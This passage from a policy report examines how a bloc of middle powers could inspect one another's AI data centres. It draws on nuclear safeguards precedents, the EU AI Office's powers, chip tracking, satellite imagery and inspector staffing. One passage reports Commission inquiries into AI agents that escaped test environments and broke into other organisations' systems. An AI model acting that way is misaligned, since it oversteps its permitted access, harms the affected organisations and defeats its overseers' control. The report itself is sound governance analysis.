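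- **A guard processor.** A separate secure chip sits beside each AI chip, compares its activity with the declared work and can sit in a casing that destroys the AI chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Each of these methods also has to keep the inspectors' tests secret, because a developer that knows exactly which tests they will run can prepare a model to pass them. But a developer that doesn't know may fear that a test is designed to copy its weights. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the program release only a tiny amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", so that even a malicious test could reveal little.

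Monitoring devices raise the same concern, because a sensor on a network cable could also be used for spying. All the members would have to examine the sensor's design and check that the installed device matched the design. A regional agency could begin at publicly owned computing centres that do little secret work, where members could test their equipment and learn how long inspections take before asking private companies to let them in. Shavit recommends that willing companies also practise physical inspections, because this would give governments better estimates of the cost.

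## Could middle powers check one another without great-power intelligence?

Middle powers could probably check each other's declared data centres without American or Chinese intelligence, and they could find many of the large undeclared ones. They would struggle to find a small secret site that a member's government was helping to hide. Convincing Washington and Beijing that the group was keeping its promises would depend mostly on whether those two accepted its evidence. The group could watch the United States and China build data centres, but it could not tell what the chips were computing.

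### Where the IAEA's tips came from

Krawec divides the IAEA's information into what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including public sources and information governments volunteer about each other. Analysts compare the three. In some of the agency's hardest cases, information from other governments determined where inspectors tried to go.

The first evidence against North Korea came in 1992 from the IAEA's own samples, which suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. The samples could not show inspectors where to look for more evidence. American intelligence then found two apparent nuclear waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to camouflage. TIME reported that the IAEA hoped to avoid another embarrassment after its failure in Iraq. On 9 February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection.

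IAEA staff took the case to the agency's Board to win political support. In an interview recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalled that staff showed the Board satellite images. The earlier images showed the waste area, and later ones showed it covered with earth, grass and newly planted trees. The images were enough for the Board to back the request. North Korea still refused, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA.

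North Korea complained that the IAEA was acting on an enemy's intelligence. The complaint might have carried more weight if the pictures had been the only evidence, but they were consistent with a discrepancy the IAEA had found in its own laboratory work.

The IAEA had more difficulty with Iran. From 2005 the United States showed it documents, reportedly from a smuggled laptop, that described work related to a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA was not allowed to give Iran copies of much of this material, so inspectors asked about papers that the Iranians could not examine. In 2011 the agency judged the information credible overall, partly because it came from more than ten member states as well as its own inquiries. Israel later seized a large archive in Tehran and publicly identified a warehouse in the city. When IAEA inspectors took samples at the warehouse in 2019,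 they found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained.

In both countries, inspectors used intelligence to decide where to look, and the IAEA's own measurements made its findings harder to dismiss. A compute agency could work the same way, since an inspector who enters a suspicious building can see whether it is full of AI chips. But the inspector would have to arrive quickly, because the owner of a secret data centre could load the chips onto lorries and leave no evidence, whereas uranium particles can stay in a warehouse for years.

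A government that supplies intelligence tips also chooses which countries to leave out. This is the main reason for middle powers to want their own sources, even if every American tip they receive is accurate.

### Where the chips are and who runs them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates, using customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This leaves about 18% for everyone else. China's share is less certain than the US share, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is hidden.

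According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France used to lead in supercomputing but had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025. Most countries have even less AI computing capacity. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that Oxford researchers had found AI chips at large cloud computing sites in only 33 countries, and equipment for training models in only 24 of those.

Many data centres in middle powers also have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. The table shows each operator group's share of that investment.

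| Operator | All projects | Projects described as AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (outside China) | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | about 0% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity. Their sample includes China, where American firms have few operations, so the American share in middle powers is probably somewhat higher than the figure in the table.

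American firms are also the main customers in data centres that other companies own. In *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against the expansion, cites a McKinsey projection that the biggest technology companies will account for 65% of European data centre demand by 2028. It gives the example of DATA4, which is headquartered in France. A Bermuda-based investment firm holds all the voting rights in DATA4, and technology giants have long-term contracts for most of its capacity. American providers have 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share has fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15%, according to ITPro's *US companies dominate the European cloud market*.

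### What a host government can learn

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Canada, in a building rented from a property firm, and rents 10,000 of the chips to a start-up from a third country. Canada's government can find out a good deal about the building. It can require permits for construction and generators, ask the utility how much electricity the site uses, and ask customs officers what equipment came in. It could also pass a law that lets inspectors enter and count the chips.

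Canada would find it harder to learn who is using the chips and for what. The property firm may know only which cloud company is its tenant. The cloud company knows who pays for the chips, but it may keep those records in the United States. Even the cloud company's name can be hard to discover. SOMO notes that Amazon became known as a tenant of a Paris data centre because a contractor disclosed it, and cites reports that Microsoft persuaded the EU to treat important information about data centres as confidential.

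Canada and the United States can both claim authority over this site, Canada because the building is on its territory and the United States because the operator is American. The United States can order the company to hand over data stored abroad, and China has similar powers over Chinese firms. Richardson and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could keep records for the American government, check what AI companies report and enforce American rules overseas. The United States might then know more about a Canadian site than Canada does.

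A host government could require companies, as a condition of their operating licence, to keep customer records in the country and show them to the regional inspectors. A company might face conflicting orders if Washington objected. Few middle powers would want that dispute, because they depend on American companies for both chips and cloud services. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on other countries' dependence on the United States and China, argues that whoever controls the compute can ignore rules when they matter most. It recommends that middle powers pool enough compute of their own as a fallback. Inspections would also be easier at a publicly owned site, where no foreign government has jurisdiction over the operator.

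### Finding a site that nobody declared

A regional agency would need other evidence to find a data centre that a member had left off its list. In the earlier example, a cheat needed about 9,000 chips to finish a forbidden run within a year. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 chips would draw up to roughly 13 megawatts (MW), including the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so the agency would be looking for a fairly small site.

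Private researchers can already use satellite images to find and measure large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch traced Amazon data centres in Mississippi. A newspaper report led its researchers to the right county, where they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Modern AI data centres usually have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses. Epoch estimates how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling fans, and it thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

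The researchers had a lead before they started searching. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that commercial images are good for following construction but poor for finding data centres without a lead. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing a country the size of Italy, about 300,000 square kilometres, once would therefore cost at least $4.5 million, nearly as much as ABACC spends in a year. A 13 MW site might also fit inside an existing building. Epoch warns that its database may be missing many sites below 100 MW, and that a standard Amazon building with no obvious fans outside can hold tens of thousands of chips.

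**Permits and electricity records** can help an agency decide where to point a satellite. Local authorities in the United States often publish applications for backup generators, which give the number of generators and sometimes the owner. In Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus data centre, the utility published the location and capacity of substations. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

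Electricity records are weaker evidence of computing. Dutch researchers cited by SOMO found that data centres in the Netherlands use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, and a factory can easily use 13 MW. More seriously, the government under suspicion may control these records. They can expose a company hiding something from its government, but are much less useful if the government is involved.

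A state cannot easily falsify both sides of its foreign trade records, because the other country keeps its own. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It has also estimated smuggling from indictments, journalism and the number of dealers reselling chips in China. The results range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

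Members of a regional agency could routinely compare their records and ask about every mismatch, which might reveal chips entering a country through an unusual route. But the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate is more than a hundred times larger than the 9,000 chips in the example, and a customs record gives the importer's address, which may not be where the chips ended up.

Middle powers have an unusual advantage in using suppliers' records, because many important chip suppliers are based there. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and materials. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and TSMC, the main processor maker, is Taiwanese.

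ASML's records show which factories can make advanced chips, so they would help to reveal a secret chip factory, while memory and processor sales show how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to calculate the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that chip sales require and compare the totals with known supply. Each H100 has five stacks of memory, so 9,000 of them would need 45,000 stacks. This check could expose a large unreported production line but not 9,000 missing chips, which are less than 0.05% of the 20.2 million that Epoch counts worldwide.

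To find those, the agency would have to track individual chips by serial number from the factory to a data centre. Taiwanese companies also assemble many of the servers, so they often know the first delivery address. But American companies such as Nvidia design the chips and hold many of the sales records, and Washington could stop them from sharing those records. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may increasingly spread training across many ordinary-looking sites.

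**Whistleblowers.** Engineers, electricians and security guards would know about a secret data centre, and some could recognise that it should be on the declared list. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Whistleblowers can face severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear work in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A group of states could offer whistleblowers residence and work in another member country, which a government acting alone cannot offer people in its own territory.

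These sources are more useful together, provided that a single deception cannot defeat several of them. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images, permit and grid records, customs comparisons and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But if the government runs the site, falsifies its permit records and brings the chips in through a route that leaves no customs mismatch, only satellite images and whistleblowers remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

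Peer checking therefore looks reasonable for states that mainly worry about companies breaking the rules, but risky for states that suspect each other's governments. Even then, a 51% chance of exposure might deter a government that valued its reputation.

### What the test-ban network shows about sharing data

States have pooled their sensors before. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. But its organisation has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their measurements to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its own analysis with all the treaty's signatories.

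The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, using the same recordings as every other government. When North Korea carried out its first test in 2006, the CTBTO's network was incomplete, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion and a station in northern Canada later detected traces of radioactive gas. A government with no spy satellites could examine this evidence without having to ask the United States what had happened.

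Middle powers could share satellite images of data centres on similar terms. The agency would buy the images and give every member the originals, so nobody would have to trust its interpretation. Governments can cut off commercial images, as the United States briefly did to Ukraine in March 2025, but members would not need to depend on American suppliers. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images sharp enough to show land clearing, and the European company Airbus sells much more detailed ones. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea also have reconnaissance satellites.

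The comparison with nuclear test monitoring fails when inspectors need to know what a site is doing. A large underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that the testing state cannot stop at its border, and their pattern helps analysts distinguish it from an earthquake. A training run mainly gives off heat, as does any other heavy use of the same chips. No known remote sensor could distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one, so shared images could lead inspectors to a building but could not replace a visit.

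The network's data are open, but it also depends partly on the great powers. The United States, Russia and China all host stations, and the United States is one of the largest contributors to its budget of well over $100 million a year. The network is good evidence that many governments can share a set of sensors, but weaker evidence that middle powers could pay for one by themselves.

### Proving compliance to Washington and Beijing

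A bloc that wanted to reassure the United States and China would not need much intelligence of its own, because both governments could compare its reports with what they already knew. But it would face the same difficulty as Euratom did in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union objected to allies inspecting each other. China might raise the same objection to a group that included Japan, Britain or South Korea.

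Publishing an annual conclusion would do little to answer this. The agency could give both governments the same evidence, such as seal records, serial numbers and satellite images, and let observers from each choose some of the sites to visit. The IAEA similarly insisted on taking its own measurements when dealing with Euratom. Members would probably want something in return, because they would be showing details of their data centres to the two countries whose companies compete hardest with theirs.

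An inspectorate run by middle powers may also be useful to the great powers. The United States worries that Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, and a credible inspectorate could show that its members' data centres were not serving them. China has less reason to be interested. It would also start with less information, because American firms operate many of the sites and only the United States could check the agency's findings against their records. But if the two countries ever limited AI training at home, China would want to know that American developers were not moving their work to Canada or Europe.

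### Watching the United States and China

Outsiders can learn a lot about Chinese data centres without an intelligence service. *Huawei Horinger*, by the private research group Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 MW for its computers. It expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The estimates come from satellite images, counts of cooling fans, company statements and information about which chips were available. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

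Outsiders could therefore partly check some of the two powers' promises. If the United States and China agreed to declare every site above 500 MW, a middle-power agency could compare their lists with its own images and publish any omissions it found. The largest data centres, where the biggest training runs are most likely to take place, are also the easiest to see.

A complete count of the world's AI compute is much further away. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 45% of the total, with a plausible range from 30% to 78%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits and local newspapers supply much of the detail. China publishes less. A bloc that relied on public sources would therefore see American violations more clearly than Chinese ones, and would look biased even if it treated both countries alike.

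No outside observer could check a limit on training. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a data centre, even after measuring it accurately. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government itself cannot know how China is using its chips without rules that make sellers and cloud companies identify their customers. If that is right, better satellites would not be enough, and middle powers would need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. Neither government has offered such access to the other or to anyone else.

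### Would it matter if frontier training happens elsewhere?

Critics could fairly ask why middle powers should inspect one another. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the two countries will still own most of the world's compute in 2031, with Europe owning about 5% and all other countries about 11%. If the danger comes from the most capable systems, inspectors in Ottawa or Madrid would be checking places where it is unlikely to arise.

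The United States may also be able to do much of the work alone. Five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, and the American government can regulate them wherever their data centres are. Scher and Thiergart accept that international agreements on AI might not be necessary, at least for a while, if export controls preserved America's lead and strong security stopped rivals from stealing its models. The government could then control frontier development through domestic law. On this view, a middle-power agency would spend money and diplomatic effort on the small part of the work that the United States couldn't do alone.

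Middle powers have a small share of the world's compute, but a small share of a very large total is still a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have about 3 million, more than 300 times the 9,000 needed for the example run of 10^26 FLOP. This comparison exaggerates how easily anyone could assemble a forbidden run, because most of those chips are busy with other work and belong to many different owners. It still shows that middle powers could break a fixed limit even though they are far behind. The objection that their share is too small to matter is stronger against a limit that rises with the frontier, because few sites in middle powers could reach it.

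The agency would also matter more if Washington and Beijing agreed to limits. Developers would then have a reason to move training to countries without limits, and the two governments would need a way to tell whether they were doing so. But that added value depends on an agreement that does not exist. Until there is one, the agency could gain experience and, like ABACC in its first years, build a record of honest reporting.

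Some middle powers could in principle use their place in the chip supply chain to demand that large buyers declare where their chips go. The United States and China both need machines, memory or processors from companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Making this demand would be a considerable risk for those four governments, since their companies earn much of their income from these customers and some of the four rely on American technology and military protection. They would also have less leverage over the United States, where most of the chips are, than over China, which Epoch estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

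None of this would stop dangerous frontier training now. As long as the United States and China refused inspectors, the agency would mainly keep developers from using its members' data centres to avoid limits imposed elsewhere.

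## Which blocs could set up such an agency, and how would it be organised?

The European Union is closest to being able to run a compute agency because it can already give orders directly to AI companies, but its AI rules cover the models that companies sell, not the chips they use. No existing group of states has all four things it would need: legal power over data centre operators, enough chips on its territory to be worth checking, people who could inspect them, and governments that trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

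### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Its formal powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

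Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can request source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure on which the model runs. They can also make the company switch off logging that would record what they tested. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company may exceed this threshold if it notifies the Commission and manages the risks. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 33 days and 1,000 chips in about 11 months. Developers add up their own compute, and the Act doesn't assign anyone to check the total by counting chips.

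The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A compute agency that relied on operators' declarations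 would have the same problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. This would be a serious gap for a compute agency, because a developer can finish a forbidden training run long before it sells anything.

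The Act also differs from Euratom in what it covers. Euratom covers the uranium in a Spanish factory whoever buys the fuel. The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It therefore covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Spain, but might not cover one trained in Spain and sold only in Asia.

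Physical access is the other large difference. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a legal note from 2025, noted that the Commission had no direct power to inspect premises or interview staff unless it took on the role of a national market regulator. Amendments in July 2026 widened that role. Under the Act's *Article 75a*, AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. These powers cover AI systems, chiefly products whose maker also developed the underlying model. Inspectors could enter a chatbot company's offices, but a hall it rents in someone else's data centre might not count as its premises.

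Euratom also inspects routinely and receives accounts every month. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model only if the documents it has are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The most useful feature of both systems is an executive that can act directly against companies, with a court that can review its decisions. Their shared weakness is a military exemption, which in the AI Act covers systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

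The AI Office has few staff for its existing work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 staff in the office's two main enforcement units, about 40 more posts expected in 2027, and a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise them. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Euratom had more than 130 inspectors in 2016, and their job was much better understood than supervising AI models.

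The EU could build a chip declaration on rules it already has. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use each year. By the estimate used earlier, 500 kilowatts would run only about 350 H100 chips, so every site with more than 1,000 should already be reporting. Adding chip numbers and owners to these reports would be a modest legal change. A right to count the chips would be a bigger change, and the EU spent much of 2026 postponing AI duties.

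### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina have the longest experience of inspecting each other, but ABACC's rules cover only nuclear material, so the two countries would need a new agreement to verify AI commitments. ABACC's inspectors know how to use seals, sample an inventory and carry out unannounced inspections, but they would have to learn about chips and computing logs, or the countries would have to recruit other people.

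The governments of Brazil and Argentina both want more data centres. Brazil adopted a plan in 2024 to spend about 23 billion reais on AI by 2028, including a large public supercomputer, and TikTok has announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 MW in Argentina. A 500 MW site could hold about 350,000 H100 chips, enough to finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The project is doubtful, however, because Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

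Brazil and Argentina differ most over regulation. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, wrote that Brazil favoured it, while Argentina's government encouraged a lack of rules to attract investors. She also warned that new governments in the region often drop their predecessors' policies, and that the region's declarations on AI cannot be enforced. ABACC has outlasted many changes of government, but outside pressure gave both countries a reason to want it. Chip suppliers could create similar pressure by making inspection a condition of large sales. Without such pressure, Argentina would have little reason to accept a limit that might drive investors away.

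### The Nordic countries

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden have cheap electricity, cool weather and close political ties. In 2025, developers announced a 230 MW site at Narvik in northern Norway, with plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips, which could finish the example run in about a month or less. Finland hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer that it shares with several other European countries, where inspectors could practise without asking a private company for access.

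The region has unusually relevant expertise. From 2007, Norway worked with Britain on ways for inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without learning its design. The two countries ran exercises with a mock warhead and built a measuring device that showed only whether an object passed inspection. Inspectors who need to check a training run without seeing the model face a similar problem.

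A Nordic agency would be legally awkward, because Denmark, Finland and Sweden belong to the EU while Norway and Iceland adopt only part of its law. The Nordic Council of Ministers, the governments' forum for cooperation, cannot order a company to open its data centre, so the five states would have to pass matching national laws. They also have little reason to doubt one another, so they might do better to pool their inspectors, as the Benelux countries do, and use them to reassure outsiders about data centres that foreign companies run on Nordic territory.

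### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network in San Francisco. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Christoph lists the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea among its members. A report published by CEBRI describes the first eight institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers, and recommends that Brazil's institute be advisory too.

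The network has skilled people, and some of its members are well funded. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the British institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's budget. But the institutes depend largely on companies' voluntary cooperation, and they test what models can do rather than count an operator's chips. The United States is also a member, so the network can't be used to verify commitments without American participation. It could still help a smaller agency by developing common methods, such as ways to estimate the compute used in a training run.

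### Proposals to build AI together

Published proposals for middle-power cooperation are mostly about building AI, and none seems to set out how members would inspect each other's data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot catch up alone, should pool computing power, talent and data to develop advanced models. An article from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, makes a similar case for a partnership of democratic states. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how they were trained. The article acknowledges that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first, and that chips and electricity have been much harder to pool than other resources.

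Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* uses "agency" to mean freedom of action, not an inspectorate. It proposes a joint effort by Europe, Japan and others, who would work inside American-led groups where interests coincide and independently elsewhere. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, doubts that middle powers are equipped to compete at the AI frontier, given their past failures to get close to it.

These projects could nevertheless make verification easier. Inspectors could visit a jointly owned computing centre first, and could also use it as the trusted place to rerun samples of declared training. But a bloc racing to build its own frontier model would be less willing to accept a limit on training, and outsiders would have good reason to ask who was inspecting the bloc.

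Proposals that include verification usually start from national rules or a worldwide body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments regulate according to the amount of compute, with pre-approvals and reports on data centre use, and that an International AI Agency monitor and harmonise these national systems. A regional agency could operate between the national and international levels, as ABACC and Euratom do between their members and the IAEA.

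### Who inspected under earlier treaties

In April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements to look for lessons for AI. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

| Who inspects | Two-state agreements (61 mechanisms) | Larger agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---:|---:|
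| The states themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An institution, either new or existing | 5% | 47% |

Institutions ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which in arms control usually means inspections that follow a suspicion. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. For the near term, they recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories bilaterally while preparing an international inspectorate.

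Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same data to argue for a new worldwide inspectorate with three layers:

- a monitoring network that collects electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteer
- on-site inspections, either routine or in response to an anomaly or a member's request
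- automatic challenge inspections when the monitoring data show something unusual, so that no government has to accuse another

They want the automatic trigger because governments have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally. A regional agency would have a similar problem, since its members are neighbours who trade with one another and may prefer not to ask for one. But the trigger depends on accurate data, and operators can still rewrite their own logs.

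In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provided for verification. The American–Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. They found that agreements among many states had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. They attributed this to politics, since the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand inspections. A small group of similar middle powers might come closer to that balance than a worldwide treaty would.

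The numbers cover what treaties provided for, not whether anyone caught cheating. One treaty can contain many mechanisms, so a few detailed American–Soviet agreements probably account for much of the 95%. The research came out of a two-day event, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties where the other two teams count 31. Wan and colleagues chose the weights for their scores. Neither article on inspector types mentions ABACC, which is hard to classify because two states own it and lend it their own people. The 95% therefore reflects what pairs of states usually did and is not evidence that a joint agency would have worked worse.

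### Five choices in the founding agreement

ABACC and Euratom answered the main organisational questions differently.

| Question | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors? | National nuclear bodies, which lend them | The European Commission |
| Who sees the findings? | Staff and commissioners from both countries, and the IAEA; the public gets yearly totals | The Commission and the IAEA; the public can read decisions against companies |
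| What follows an anomaly? | Rechecks, possibly a special inspection, then a decision by the two governments | Questions to the company, then sanctions or a court case |
| How does the worldwide body use the work? | The IAEA inspects jointly and draws its own conclusion | The IAEA shares tasks and draws its own conclusion |
| How does a member leave? | By ending the two-country agreement, which also ends the agreement with the IAEA | By leaving the EU, normally within two years of giving notice |

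A compute agency could combine the two staffing models. Data centre engineers from another member state could make the site visits, as ABACC's inspectors do, while permanent staff analysed logs and handled any information that revealed customers or models. Borrowed engineers must not work for a competitor of the company they inspect. The Commission's regulation on AI evaluations offers a possible test, which covers an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

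All members could see how many chips each site has, but only the permanent staff would see evidence about workloads. ABACC's practice of resolving discrepancies quietly would be risky here, because a large site can finish a forbidden run in about a month. The agreement could require the staff to tell every member about any discrepancy still unexplained after, say, two weeks.

ABACC's commissioners could deadlock over an accusation, but a group of three or more states could exclude the suspected member from the vote. Penalties are harder to impose, because most groups of middle powers have no common court like the EU's. Each member could make false chip declarations a crime under its own law, but this would not help if the government itself were cheating. If the group shared a computing centre, it could suspend a member's access while inspections continued. Ending the agreement, which is ABACC's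 last resort, would also end inspections.

No worldwide inspectorate for compute exists yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November Brussels was looking at a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Its prospects are unclear. A worldwide body would probably insist on taking some of its own measurements, as the IAEA did. A regional agency could prepare for this from its first day by keeping its original records, using published methods and inviting outside observers to pick serial numbers. That would be much easier than reconstructing the evidence years later.

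The agency would need stricter withdrawal terms than ABACC or Euratom has, because a departing state would keep its chips and could start a forbidden run the next day. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 11 months for the example run, so members could require a year's notice, with inspections continuing throughout. A government determined to cheat could shut the inspectors out, but that would at least warn the others. Members should also agree on who keeps the inspection records after a state leaves, since the records would contain commercial secrets from every member.

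### Inspectors for 40 data centres

ABACC's inspectors spent about 7 days per facility in 2024. At that rate, a group with 40 declared data centres would need 280 inspector-days a year at the sites. ABACC's inspectors were available for more than twice as many days as they spent at facilities. With the same ratio, the new agency would need about 620 days of inspectors' time a year, or three full-time people working 200 days each.

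This estimate is probably too low, because ABACC's average includes many laboratories and stores, and the IAEA does part of the work in Brazil and Argentina. A compute agency would have no such partner, and it would need frequent visits to catch misuse that doesn't involve removing chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that the group has 2 sites with 100,000 chips each, 8 with 30,000 and 30 with 10,000, together about a quarter of the estimated compute outside the United States and China. To make sure that at least one visit falls during a forbidden run at any single site, inspectors visit the largest sites monthly, the middle ones quarterly and the rest twice a year. If two inspectors spend three days on each visit, the 116 visits a year take about 700 inspector-days. Examining 50 chips per site for tampering once a year, at five chips per inspector-day, adds another 400.

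| | ABACC's average | Invented schedule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspector-days at sites | 280 | 1,100 |
| Days including travel and preparation | 620 | 2,450 |
| Full-time inspectors needed | 3 | 12 |
| Part-time inspectors, at ten days each on site | 28 | 110 |

The schedule averages about 3 visits per site, not far above the 2.3 yearly activities per facility at ABACC. The IAEA's rate is also about 2.3, based on Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures of roughly 3,000 activities at 1,300 facilities. Most of the extra effort therefore comes from longer visits. Trustworthy logs on the chips would shorten the visits, but the first year would require more inspection time because inspectors would need to establish what every site contained.

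Even 12 inspectors could be expensive if they need machine learning expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate at $80,000–130,000 a year, and senior machine learning engineers' pay at $500,000–3 million. Twelve inspectors would cost about $1.6 million a year at $130,000 each, but $6 million at $500,000 each, which is more than ABACC's entire budget. The agency could keep most salaries near the lower figure, because a good data centre technician can count chips and check cables. It would also need a few specialists to examine logs and rerun training samples, and they would be the hardest staff to hire and keep.

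The estimate leaves out the cost of searching for undeclared sites, including satellite images, and of any computing centre for rerunning training. A group that wanted the agency to do this work would have to budget for it separately, and it could easily cost more than the inspectors.
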